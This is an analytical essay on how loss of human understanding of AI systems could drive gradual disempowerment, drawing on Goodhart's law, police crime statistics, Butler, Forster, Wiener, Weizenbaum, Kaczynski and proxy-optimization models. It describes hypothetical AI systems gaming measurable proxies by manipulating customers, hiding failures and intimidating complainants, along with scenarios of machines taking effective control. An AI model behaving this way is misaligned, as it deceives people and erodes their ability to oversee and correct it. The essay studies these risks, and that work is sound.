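# Loss of human comprehension as a mechanism in gradual disempowerment scenarios

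## What it means to lose comprehension, and three roles the loss can play

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of people's influence over the economy, the state and culture as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces them, without any coordinated seizure of power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues introduced the concept in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), where they call people disempowered when they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". They argue that this could come about through many separate decisions to let a more competitive machine do what a person used to do. No machine has to lie or rebel for this to happen. By October 2026, CBS News had presented the idea to a general audience in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026).

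Earlier writing on AI risk mostly concerned a sudden takeover, in which a very capable system with its own goals outwits its makers and seizes control. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the "decisive" hypothesis and contrasts it with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms weaken institutions until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Gradual disempowerment is also slow but needs no collapse. In the milder version that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the economy grows and people may live well, but they direct less and less of what happens. People would presumably notice a takeover once it had happened, but a slow loss of influence has no such moment, so much depends on whether they understand what is going on around them.

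Most accounts of the process do include a stage at which that understanding fails. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a scenario in which government officials find that they do not understand the AI systems running key services well enough to change them, though the organisation is very uncertain how likely such scenarios are. It is less clear whether this failure causes the loss of control, merely accompanies it, or makes it permanent.

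### Three grades of comprehension

Comprehension here means people's ability to judge why a system does what it does, whether that is good for them, and how to change it. People can have more or less of it. *Explicating objectual understanding*, a paper in the philosophy of science, says that how well a person understands a subject depends partly on how well she grasps a theory of it, meaning how well she can use the theory. Three uses of a theory matter most when the subject is a system that people live under, and each demands more than the one before.

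Suppose an AI system runs a battery factory. It buys the materials, schedules the production lines and changes the process over time. A manager who has watched the factory for a year can predict that a large order will lead to night runs and that a cold week will slow the drying ovens. She doesn't need to know why, and her predictions will hold as long as conditions resemble those she has seen.

Suppose the system now proposes a new solvent for the coating line that would cut costs by a tenth. To judge whether the proposal is good, someone has to know how the solvent affects lungs and groundwater, what the cost forecast leaves out, and which alternatives the system passed over. The manager may correctly predict that costs will fall and still be unable to judge whether the change would be good for the town.

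The most demanding grade of comprehension is knowing enough to redesign the factory or stop it safely. Anyone can stop it by cutting the power, but stopping it without starting a fire or leaving a hospital short of batteries requires knowing what depends on what.

A person can have one of these abilities without the others. A safety inspector may see that the solvent is a bad idea but not know how to build a better line. People probably lose the ability to redesign a system first, since running it routinely gives them no practice at redesigning it, and they may still be able to predict its behavior for years afterwards. That would make the loss hard to notice, because people who predict a system well tend to feel that they understand it. Good manuals would not be enough to preserve understanding. Strevens (2024) argues that understanding requires grasping a correct explanation as well as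 possessing it, and that grasping it means being able to recognize the things it mentions when one meets them. On this account, a manager who reads that the solvent is safe "because it is not volatile", but who could not pick out a volatile compound, does not understand why the solvent is safe.

No single person ever comprehends the whole factory. The chemist does not know the control software, and the accountant knows neither. In his 1917 lecture *Science as a Vocation*, the sociologist Max Weber observed that a streetcar passenger who is not a physicist has no idea how the car comes to move, and does not need to know, since he can count on its behavior. According to Weber, modern people instead have the "knowledge or belief" that they could find out whenever they wanted to. A society comprehends its streetcars through specialists, provided that the specialists exist and that other people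 can find them and check one against another. Individual ignorance is therefore normal and mostly harmless. In disempowerment scenarios, people lose the option of finding out, because no specialist or team of specialists could work out why the system does what it does. Weber's phrase "knowledge or belief" also allows for the belief to outlast the knowledge. A town might go on assuming that somebody understands the factory long after the last process engineer has retired.

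Comprehension is different from control, and the tests below depend on keeping them separate. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They give four requirements: people must be able to set and reset their goals; they need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; they need enough capacity to deal with obstacles; and the goals of the system's parts must fit its larger goals. Comprehension is not one of the four. People can have control without it, as Weber's passenger does when he gets to his stop knowing nothing about motors. They can also understand something they don't control, as an astronomer understands an eclipse. But comprehension supports several of the requirements, since a town that cannot judge the solvent proposal may never realise that it should reset a goal.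 Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control at one level and keep it at a higher one, so the town might have no say over solvents but still decide whether to have a factory.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

People who run large systems seldom observe directly what they care about, so they steer by a proxy, something they can measure in its place. In England and Wales the public wants less crime, but nobody can count every crime, so managers and ministers have watched the number that the police record. For years many forces also had numerical targets to meet, which gave officers a reason to downgrade crimes after taking the reports. The chair of a parliamentary committee gave the example of an attempted burglary in a statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Public Administration Select Committee* (2014). UK Parliament's *Why we can't rely on police recorded crime statistics*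 (2014) presents the committee's findings that police in many areas under-recorded crime, especially sexual offences, and that targets gave them a perverse incentive to do so.

A large household survey that asks people which crimes they have suffered and reported gives a rough measure of the gap. According to the Police Foundation's *The shifting sands of recorded crime* (2015), the police recorded just over 90 percent of the crimes that respondents said they had reported in 2003/04, soon after a new national recording standard came in. By 2012/13 the share had fallen to around 70 percent. Targets may not account for all of the fall. The Police Foundation supposes that the effect of the new standard wore off and attention to data quality slackened, though it also notes that performance management in policing was at its height in the same years.

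This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1975 work on monetary policy, he wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control (reproduced in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

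Manheim and Garrabrant separate four ways in which this happens. Only the adversarial kind involves people with other goals manipulating the measure, as the police officers did. In the simplest kind, the proxy *M* equals the goal *G* plus some random error *X*, so anyone who picks the options with the highest *M* is selecting for a high *X* as well as a high *G*. If *G* and *X* are independent, normally distributed and equally spread out, an option that scores ten points above average on the proxy will on average be only five points above average on the goal. A proxy can also fail because someone pushes it to values at which its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Or the intervention can break that relationship, as when a developer chooses a site for its wind and then builds so many windmills there that they slow the wind.

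How much harm a flawed proxy does depends on how hard it is optimized. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews the effects of extreme selection on a proxy that equals the true goal plus an error. If very large values are more common in the goal than in the error, optimizing harder keeps helping. As very large errors become relatively more common, optimization first becomes useless and then harmful, with the goal getting worse as the proxy improves. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related result for an idealized agent that maximizes a proxy reward. A sufficiently capable agent causes catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. If the agent's capabilities are limited enough, a suitable proxy with only modest information can still leave things better than they were.

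A theorem about one agent does not transfer directly to a police force or an economy, but it suggests why a crude target might work tolerably well when busy officials pursue it and do serious harm when AI systems capable of proxy optimization do. Proxy optimization is a strong search for whatever raises the proxy, whether or not it serves the goal behind it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano built the first half of his 2019 essay *What failure looks like* on the possibility of such harm.

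In the British case, concern about targets led the police inspectorate to begin auditing crime records in 2014. HMICFRS's *How effectively do the police record crime?* estimates that forces recorded 80.5 percent of the crimes they should have in 2014 and 94.8 percent in 2023–25, and that the number left out fell from over 800,000 to about 285,000 a year. This is an example of what the rest of this account calls patching, which means noticing that a proxy no longer tracks its goal and correcting the proxy or restricting its use. The patching was slow and is incomplete. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* (2024) still listed improvements that the regulator considered critical before it would reassess the figures. People could patch the figures only because they had other ways to get at the facts. Otherwise they would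 have mistaken falling figures and met targets for success. The survey supplied a second count, a serving constable named James Patrick came forward about the police count, and inspectors could read the record of a call and say what crime it described.

### Three roles and a test for each

In a bad outcome for the battery factory discussed earlier, it meets every production target, but the groundwater is deteriorating and the town cannot get anything changed. Nobody in the town understands the factory anymore, either. This lack of understanding might be connected to the bad outcome in more than one way.

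Lost comprehension is a cause of disempowerment if keeping it, with all else equal, would have kept control. In the town's case, the loss was a cause if engineers who still understood the process would have spotted the solvent problem in time and the town would have had it fixed. This comparison holds everything else the same, including the AI system's abilities, the competition from other factories and the redundancies. That is difficult in practice because a town keeps engineers who understand a factory by employing them, and employed engineers can also strike or threaten to leave. An example of a place that kept both its understanding and its control therefore doesn't, by itself, show which of the two protected the other.

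There is an objection to giving comprehension this much weight. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) complains that gradual scenarios describe a society sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He points out that people respond to their interpretation of a situation rather than to the facts, just as depositors can ruin a sound bank by believing it unsound. If so, a town could rise against a factory it did not understand at all. The argument seems right about stopping a harm but less convincing about fixing its cause, because angry residents who do not know that the solvent is to blame may well close the wrong production line.

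Lost comprehension is a symptom if something else removes both understanding and control, so that restoring understanding would not restore control. For example, if the owners dismissed the engineers because the AI system was cheaper, the town would lose both the engineers' knowledge of the process and the bargaining leverage it had because the owners needed its labor. Even if every resident then came to understand the factory perfectly and could explain what was happening to their water, the owners would still have no reason to listen.

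The loss of comprehension is a point of no return if recovery requires the understanding that is gone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people have lost their influence, and they permanently lack any realistic means of restoring it. To test whether the loss of comprehension meets the second condition, suppose the town has everything else it needs. A court hands it the factory, the owners comply, and the residents agree on what they want. If they still cannot run the factory differently, safely do without it, or relearn the process from what remains, the loss has made recovery impossible, whatever first took their control away. If the town could instead train new engineers in ten years, with the factory running tolerably in the meantime, the loss would only cause a long delay.

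A single account can give the loss of comprehension more than one of these roles. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), institutions come to treat human deliberation as a bottleneck and delegate more to AI. Delegation erodes human capacity until people can no longer contest decisions, which makes their disempowerment irreversible. If that capacity includes comprehension, as it surely does in part, then losing comprehension is both a cause in this chain and the point of no return. The loss is also an effect of delegation, but it is not a symptom, because on this account people who regained the capacity could contest decisions again.

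Loss of comprehension may also play different roles in different institutions. The imagined officials in the 80,000 Hours profile are stuck because they do not know how to change the services they run. The profile also describes hypothetical company directors who overrule their AI's advice and see the share price plummet because the AI had the better strategy. Those directors might understand the strategy completely and still be no freer to depart from it.

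The best remedy depends on which role the loss plays. If lost comprehension is a cause, it makes sense to fund systems that people can understand and to train people to understand them. If it is a symptom, the money would be better spent on whatever keeps institutions dependent on people or answerable to them, such as votes, ownership and taxes. If it is a point of no return, the urgent task is to preserve enough working knowledge to run or replace essential systems, while there are still people who have it.

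## Dependence on machines too complex to understand, from Samuel Butler to Bill Joy

The fear that people will come to depend on machines they do not understand is older than the computer. It appeared in satire, fiction, a scientific journal and a terrorist's manifesto before it entered the theory of AI risk. The writers disagreed about who would stop understanding the machines (in the earliest version, no one does), why people would go on depending on them, and what would prevent a return to life without them.

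### Dependence without ignorance

In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, wrote to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name Cellarius. His letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, applied the theory of evolution to machinery. In his account, the watch descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and usefulness to people takes the place of natural selection. Since machines were improving far faster than animals, he concluded that people were creating their own successors and would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

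The letter is partly a joke, but Butler reasons carefully about dependence. Machines need people to build, fuel and repair them, and people cannot live as they do without machines. He expects the machines to treat people kindly for that reason, and he thinks people would probably be better off domesticated than they are now. People would still understand the machines. Some would serve as their physicians, "thoroughly acquainted with their constitutions", and people would go on building new machines, at least until machines could reproduce. Since Butler's people keep their understanding, losing it cannot be the cause of their subordination.

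Butler ends by calling for the destruction of every machine, and argues that if this is impossible, our servitude has already begun. But dependence alone does not prove servitude. People who cannot give up farming still decide what to plant, and a society that cannot give up its machines may still decide which ones to build and what to use them for.

Butler returned to the subject in *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about an imaginary country that has banned advanced machinery. He recalled in a later preface that the newspaper letter was the first part of the book he wrote. The novel's narrator translates the treatise that persuaded the country to ban the machines. In *The Book of the Machines*, the chapter where the translation begins, the treatise's author fears the speed at which machines are changing rather than any existing machine, and wants the change "checked while we can still check it".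 He doubts that human abilities will improve to match. This is as close as Butler comes to describing a loss of comprehension, though in his account machines outgrow people without people forgetting anything.

The treatise also explains why people don't simply stop. Anyone who doesn't adopt better machines falls behind competitors who do, so holding back alone is ruinous. The writer then imagines taking away every tool, down to knives and clothing, along with all knowledge of mechanics, and estimates that humanity would die out in six weeks. He therefore proposes destroying only what people can spare. After a long dispute over whether to save a type of laundry mangle, the country destroys all machines invented in the previous 271 years, and it goes through civil wars that nearly ruin it. It manages to go back because its people still have older tools and know how to live by them.

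### Repair left to the machine

In Butler's letter, skilled people still repair the machines. In *The Machine Stops*, the English novelist Forster (1909) imagined a world that had lost such people. Everyone lives alone in underground rooms, and a worldwide Machine brings them food, music, conversation and air. Vashti lectures on the history of music, and her only book tells her which button to press in any situation. She can predict what each button will do but knows almost nothing else about the system that keeps her alive. Her son Kuno believes that the Machine is no longer developing "on our lines".

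In Forster's story, this ignorance developed after the Machine's designers died. They left full directions, but each of their successors mastered only a portion. The better a man knew his own duties, the less he understood his neighbor's, until no one understood the whole. Like the society Weber described, Forster's world still has specialists in the parts. But no one knows how the parts depend on one another, and the written directions cannot make up for that.

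People also give up their other ways of finding things out. When the authorities abolish the respirators needed to visit the surface, a few lecturers complain that they can no longer reach their subject matter, but they soon find that a lecture on the sea is just as stimulating when compiled from earlier lectures. One celebrated speaker advises his audience to prefer tenth-hand ideas because these are furthest from direct observation. A public that thinks this way has nothing like the household survey that exposed the gaps in British crime figures.

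Then the Machine begins to fail. Vashti hears gasping noises in her music and complains to the committee for the Mending Apparatus, the part of the Machine that repairs the rest. The committee promises a remedy. When she threatens to go to the Central Committee, she learns that complaints can reach it only through the committee she is complaining about. She comes to hear the noise as part of the melody before anyone fixes it, and other people similarly adapt to mouldy fruit and stinking bathwater. The committee admits that the Mending Apparatus needs mending only after the beds stop appearing. Amid talk of emergency measures, somebody asks the inhabitants of Sumatra to familiarize themselves with the central power station, which is in France, and soon afterwards everything stops.

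In Forster's story the loss of comprehension is irreversible. Everyone wants the beds back, but no one knows how to fix the equipment that makes repairs. Even a capable engineer might never have reached the power station, because the authorities have killed strong infants at birth and most people are too frightened of the outside to leave their rooms. The civilization dies, although Kuno says he has met people living on the surface.

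Forster's story is a poor guide to gradual disempowerment in one respect. The Machine breaks down, and its faults give people years of warning, which they ignore. A system that kept running smoothly while serving people less and less would give no such warning.

### Understanding that comes too late

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, thought that a machine could outrun its makers just by being faster, even if it worked properly and was no cleverer than they were. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, Wiener (1960) set out to refute the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He thought this belief had led many people to dismiss Butler's warning.

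Wiener's main example is a program that plays checkers. It scores each possible move by a weighted sum of factors such as pieces gained and mobility. From time to time it stops playing, works out from the record of past games which weights would have corresponded best to winning, and adopts them. After ten to twenty hours, Wiener reports, such a program could clearly beat the person who had written it. The programmer had supplied the factors and the method of adjusting their weights but could not foresee the tactics that resulted.

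Wiener grants that people may eventually be able to understand any machine, but he worries that this could happen long after the machine has finished its task, when criticism is no longer useful. He compares the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. An operator may likewise have a working off switch but no information about when to use it. In the terms of Chin and colleagues, the operator can still intervene, but the sensing half of the control loop has failed.

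Wiener also imagines a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner is bankrupted by a huge stock of unsalable bottles because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. This example is weaker than it looks as an argument about understanding, because an owner who knew exactly how the factory worked could go bankrupt in the same way if his sales figures arrived late. Faster reporting would save him. The checkers program is a harder case, because people who learned of its moves sooner still wouldn't know what the moves were for.

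Wiener's only explanation for why people keep using such machines is a comparison with slavery. A master wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but these wishes conflict, so a clever Greek slave must often have dominated his Roman owner. People would presumably keep the machine for the same reason the Roman kept the slave, because it is good at the work. The loss of understanding need not be permanent, since an owner who survives one bankruptcy can watch his inventory more closely afterward. Wiener's other example, a machine that launches a nuclear war, leaves no chance to correct the mistake. In both cases lost comprehension is a cause of the harm, because an operator who had understood soon enough would have switched the machine off.

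### Programs that nobody can safely change

In the 1960s, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and some of its users confided in it as though it understood them. By the time he published *Computer Power and Human Reason* in 1976, he was worried about programs that people had never properly understood. *Science and the Compulsive Programmer*, a chapter of that book, describes programmers who build large systems without a plan (Weizenbaum, 1976). They fix each fault as it appears, but without a theory of the whole system they cannot tell what else a repair will disturb. A computer center may come to rely on programs that only their author understands, if anyone does.

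In an extract from the book reproduced by Natalie, a blogger, Weizenbaum argues that people can write a program without understanding what it does because programming, like other writing, is more often than not experimental. People may begin a program, as they begin an essay, before they know what they think. Even knowing the general method may not be enough. A lecture slide on his views, the University of St Andrews' *What computers shouldn't do*, gives the later example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Someone can know how it works and still not know why it made a particular move.

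Weizenbaum's larger concern was institutions. *The Limits of Computation*, a recent article on the book, discusses his observation that people had installed computer systems to help them make judgments, and that these systems had become indispensable even though their users could no longer understand them. In the book he argues that, as a result, people can no longer find out what criteria a decision is based on, and they dare not change those criteria because a substantial change might disable the whole system beyond repair.

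One of his students, Rosenberg (1980), made the link between ignorance and trust explicit in her MIT master's thesis, *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*. She argues that people who use a large system they cannot understand must either do its work themselves or accept its output uncritically. She adds that incomprehensibility is relative to a person and a purpose. An airline reservation system may be clear to the clerk who uses it every day but obscure to the analyst who has to modify it. If so, a society could be full of competent users and still have nobody able to change the system, which takes the most comprehension. Rosenberg also quotes a 1972 article in which Weizenbaum wrote that responsibility had "altogether evaporated", since no human being answered for what the machine produced. Many systems had been changed by so many people that they had no identifiable author to question.

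Weizenbaum argued that people cannot simply remove such a system because they come to depend on it. An essay on Edge by the writer Nicholas Carr quotes his remark that a computer becomes indispensable once it is thoroughly integrated with a structure. Weizenbaum thought this was nearly a tautology, but a useful one because it reminds people that installing a computer may commit them irreversibly. He did not believe that American institutions had needed computers after the Second World War. In his view, they adopted computers eagerly, reorganized around them, and only then found that they could not do without them.

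People cannot scrap the system because they depend on it, and they cannot safely change it into something else because they do not understand it. An institution is trapped only when both conditions hold, since it could gradually replace a system it understood and discard one it did not need. Weizenbaum probably overstated how hard it is to change a system that people do not understand. In the late 1990s, companies and governments slowly and at great expense corrected two-digit dates throughout huge quantities of old code, much of it written by programmers who had long since left.

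### Drifting into dependence

The best-known statement of the idea comes from Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor whose bombs killed three people and injured 23 others between 1978 and 1995. His manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995), includes a short passage on intelligent machines. The inventor Ray Kurzweil quoted it in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), a generally hopeful book about computing. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read the passage in an advance copy of Kurzweil's book and found it troubling before he learned who had written it. He reprinted it in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay in *Wired* in April 2000. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous, and one of the bombs had badly injured a friend of his, but he thought the reasoning deserved an answer.

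Kaczynski asks the reader to suppose that computer scientists succeed in building machines that do everything better than people. Society might then leave the machines to make their own decisions, or some people might keep control of them. His argument about the first possibility runs roughly as follows:

1. Society, and the problems it faces, become more and more complex, while machines become more and more intelligent.
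2. People let machines make a decision whenever the machines' decisions bring better results than their own.
3. Eventually the decisions needed to keep the system running are too complex for people to make intelligently.
4. By then people depend on the system so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide".
5. The machines are therefore in effective control, although people never meant to hand over power and the machines never set out to seize it.

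Kaczynski speaks of drift because each handover is reasonable when it happens. His argument doesn't depend on people being lazy or deceived. At the third step, lost comprehension stops people from taking decisions back, and at the fourth, dependence stops them from doing without those decisions. Weizenbaum found much the same two obstacles in existing institutions, while Kaczynski's argument applies them to a whole society.

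The step from there to Kaczynski's conclusion is open to challenge. A patient cannot perform her own heart operation and might die without it, yet the surgeon does not control her life. She can choose another surgeon, ask for a second opinion or decline the operation. People who could no longer run the system might similarly keep control at a higher level, by setting its goals or choosing among rival machines. The conclusion also needs the premise that people could not make those decisions intelligently. That premise isn't absurd, since choosing between two plans for an economy requires some grasp of what each would do, but he does not argue for it.

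The claim about suicide also applies only to turning everything off at once. Butler's treatise similarly says that people would be extinct in six weeks, but it goes on to recommend a partial retreat, so the impossibility of a sudden exit does not rule out a slow one. A slow exit would require people to relearn how to do things, and the later discussion of irreversibility covers whether they could.

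Kaczynski's second possibility, in which people keep control of the machines, does not depend on a loss of comprehension. He expects a small elite to hold that control. Since the elite would no longer need anyone else's work, most people would have no influence, however well they understood the machines, and would survive only if the elite allowed it.

Kurzweil accepted much of the warning but rejected Kaczynski's remedy of destroying industrial society, because he thought there was too little nature left to return to and too many people to live on it. Joy worried more about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, whose products might copy themselves and spread out of control. He connected the passage to the more familiar problem that changes to a complex system have effects nobody can easily predict, as when the overuse of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria. He proposed relinquishment,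 meaning that people should give up the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge while they still could, which was much like what Butler's scholar had asked for in 1872.

### Whether societies would adapt

John Seely Brown, then chief scientist at Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, replied within months in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They accused Joy of tunnel vision for projecting a few technologies forward in a straight line and leaving out the society around them. They argued that governments, courts, professions, markets and protest movements redirect a technology as it spreads, so it seldom turns out as forecasters feared or hoped. Genetically modified food, they noted, had recently looked unstoppable until public opposition forced companies and governments to change course.

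The objection applies strongly to Kaczynski. The people in his argument always accept whatever gives better results. They never sue anyone, regulate an industry, or keep an inferior human service because they prefer it. The objection also applies to Forster, whose world has no rival to the Machine and almost no dissent. It applies less to Butler, because the Erewhonians respond drastically to a danger they foresee.

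But people can also adapt by getting used to a technology instead of correcting it. Joy reports that the computer designer Danny Hillis tried to reassure him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Vashti gets used to the gasping in her music. Which kind of adaptation occurs depends partly on whether people can still tell that something is wrong and what to do about it. The opponents of modified crops had scientists, farmers and food labels to argue over. Brown and Duguid are right that forecasts should include such responses, but they assume that people will be able to judge the technology, an ability the older writers feared losing.

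### What the machines would be aiming at

None of these writers fully explains why machines built to serve people would end up pursuing something else. In his letter to The Press, Butler calls the interests of people and machines inseparable. Kuno says that the Machine moves toward a goal that is not ours, but neither he nor Forster says how it acquired one. The systems Weizenbaum describes have no aims of their own, only old rules that nobody dares to revise. Kaczynski declines to guess how machines left to themselves would behave. Without an explanation, it is hard to see why drifting into dependence would turn out badly. If the machines' decisions keep producing better results, people might lose little besides control of the machines.

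Norbert Wiener warns that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it is running "had better be quite sure" that they have given it the purpose they really want. He points out that a military machine would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real nuclear wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points but sacrifice the country. The LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's Paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences* highlights this passage for its overlap with later writing on AI risk.

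Wiener explains how a machine could end up with the wrong purpose, but not why people who could see the results would fail to correct it, or why the gap between the machine's purpose and their own should widen as machines improve. Later writers offered proxy optimization as an explanation.

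## How measurable proxies outrun human understanding

Paul Christiano, then working on AI alignment at OpenAI, offered such an explanation in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want. Part I of the essay ("You get what you measure") describes a society that becomes extremely good at improving its metrics and gradually loses the ability to tell whether they still mean anything. Part II, on AI systems that seek influence for themselves, comes up again in the discussion of irreversibility.

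### Persuading Bob and helping Bob

A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work, or she can build a good predictive model of Bob and search for actions that would lead him to vote for Alice. Christiano thinks these methods are powerful for any goal that people can easily measure over a short time. They are much less useful to a friend who wants to help Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice, because no short-term measurement will show whether electing her would help create the kind of society he wants. The friend has to understand what she is doing and why it should turn out well. She can still learn from data, but she needs some understanding to know what lesson to draw from it.

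A measurable proxy is often easier to improve than the goal it stands for. It is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to raise people's reported satisfaction than to help them live well. Christiano also notes that a person's wealth on paper is easier to increase than her effective control over resources, which bears directly on disempowerment. An investor could watch her portfolio grow for years while having less and less say in how anyone used the money.

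Institutions already favor goals they can measure. Christiano expects machine learning to give those goals a greater advantage, because it lets people try a huge number of strategies and keep whatever scores best. Police officers found a few ways to meet a target without preventing any crime, and an AI system that searched millions of strategies would presumably find many more. Meanwhile, people still steer society by thinking and talking about the future they want. They could lose influence without getting any worse at this, because machine learning would push society toward measurable goals much more strongly.

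People will try to use that force by constructing proxies for what they care about, and Christiano expects the proxies to diverge from the goals. In his scenario, companies that once profited mostly by serving customers eventually profit by manipulating them, capturing regulators, extorting and stealing. Law enforcement reduces complaints and makes people feel safer, but eventually does so by hiding its failures and intimidating people who complain. A household survey would then be a less reliable check on the police, because the system is also optimizing people's sense of security.

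Patching works for a while. But as the system becomes more complex, patching becomes "too challenging for human reasoning to solve directly", and people hand that job over to trial and error too. They then have to choose whatever does the patching by its results on some measure, perhaps one that covers a longer period, and that measure is also a proxy.

The loss of comprehension enters the argument at this last step. People may never have known how the AI systems worked inside, but until then they understood policing or commerce well enough to see that a measure had gone wrong and to suggest a better one. Afterward, they can no longer do either reliably.

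### What an incomplete proxy leaves out

Christiano says that proxies will diverge from their goals but does not prove it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a mathematical model in which they must diverge under certain conditions. In the model, a person values several attributes of the world, and her utility rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point she can gain more of one attribute only by giving up some of another. She gives a robot, which stands for any AI agent, a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. The robot then changes the world step by step to raise the proxy as far as resources allow.

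If this process settles, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes, and get a higher score, so the process would not have settled.

An illustration with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose the town with the battery factory cares about output, punctual delivery and clean groundwater, and the three goods share 12 units of resources. The town's utility is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, so each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before. An even split gives each good 4 units and the town a utility of 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. The factory's AI system is scored only on output and delivery, and at the even split its score is 4. It can raise that score by moving resources away from groundwater,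 dividing them equally between the other two:

| Units left for groundwater | Measured score | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| 0 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

By the end, the measured score has risen from 4 to 4.9 and true utility has fallen from 6 to 4.9. Most of the harm comes late, since taking the first unit from groundwater lowers true utility by only about 0.03 and taking the last lowers it by 0.8. Residents who judged the policy by its early effects would have little reason to object.

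The damage in this example is limited because groundwater cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns losses without such a limit, and it has two conditions. The first, which they call compactness, means roughly that changing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. When both hold, optimizing a fixed proxy will eventually push utility below any given level, and measuring different attributes does not help as long as some are left out.

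"Consequences of Misaligned AI" applies its model to a website that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they put only the first two into the proxy because community well-being is extremely hard to measure. As the system optimizes the proxy, overall utility rises, levels off and then falls. Utility also eventually falls if the proxy uses any other pair of attributes.

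In the forthcoming philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition. It is too weak because it does not show that optimizing the proxy will do harm. The omitted attributes may hit their lower limits before things get worse than they were at the start. It is also too strong because it rules out any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get, and proxies can fail even when there is such a limit.

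Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum in the best achievable state of the world. Fully optimizing the proxy then cannot produce that state. Actual Balance holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum now and any achievable world in which it fell to the minimum would be worse than the present one. Optimizing the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing.

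The town meets both conditions when it starts from an even split. But suppose it had started with 11 units for groundwater and half a unit for each of the other goods, which gives a utility of about 4.7. Using the proxy would have taken the town through a much better state and then to complete neglect of groundwater, where its utility would be 4.9, still slightly higher than at the start. Whether a crude target does harm therefore depends partly on how well things were going without it. An AI system that maximized a few simple measures might improve a very badly run public service and damage a good one.

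These results concern the long run, and Neth acknowledges that they don't show how soon the harm would come. They also cover only proxies that leave something out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that a proxy can also fail badly by slightly rewarding a useful step as if it were the goal. In the paper's main example, reaching the goal brings a large reward, but the agent must then spend a very long time in a state that brings none. If the proxy gives even a twentieth of that reward for staying at the intermediate step, the agent does best on average by staying there and never reaching the goal.

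### Patching as a race

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how patching can succeed. In a second version of the model, the person can change the proxy or switch off the robot at regular intervals. Each time, she puts into the proxy the attributes where a little more would add the most utility for the resources used. Starting from the lopsided split, the town would reward output and delivery until the three shares were nearly even, and then stop. This reliably improves matters if the robot wastes nothing and does not change the world too much between updates. The success of patching therefore depends partly on how quickly people react compared with how quickly the system acts.

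The person needs knowledge as well as speed. In the model, she can see the whole state of the world, including the attributes she left out of the proxy, and she knows how much each one matters. Neth objects that people use proxies precisely because they cannot measure all this. He considers a less demanding rule, under which people stop optimizing when things start to get worse and then look for a better proxy. They would only need to know whether things were improving overall, but even that can be hard, since a policy's effects may be delayed and a decline may have another cause, such as a natural disaster.

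Both versions of patching need more than the lowest grade of comprehension. Knowing when to stop requires people to judge whether they are better off, and replacing the proxy also requires them to know what to change.

A second illustration, again with invented numbers, shows how people might fall behind even if they keep working at the same pace. Suppose 2 new faults appear in a society's proxies in the first year, 3 in the second, 4.5 in the third and 6.75 in the fourth, and that people can fix 4 a year. For the first two years they fix every fault with time to spare. The backlog is 0.5 at the end of the third year and 3.25 at the end of the fourth. Anyone who looked at the record after two years would reasonably have concluded that patching worked.

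The result depends on people's capacity staying the same. If it also grew by half every year, no backlog would form. The obvious way to increase it is to use AI to find and fix the faults, but this worries Christiano because people would then have to judge the AI's repairs. The illustration is optimistic because a backlog contains only the faults that somebody has noticed.

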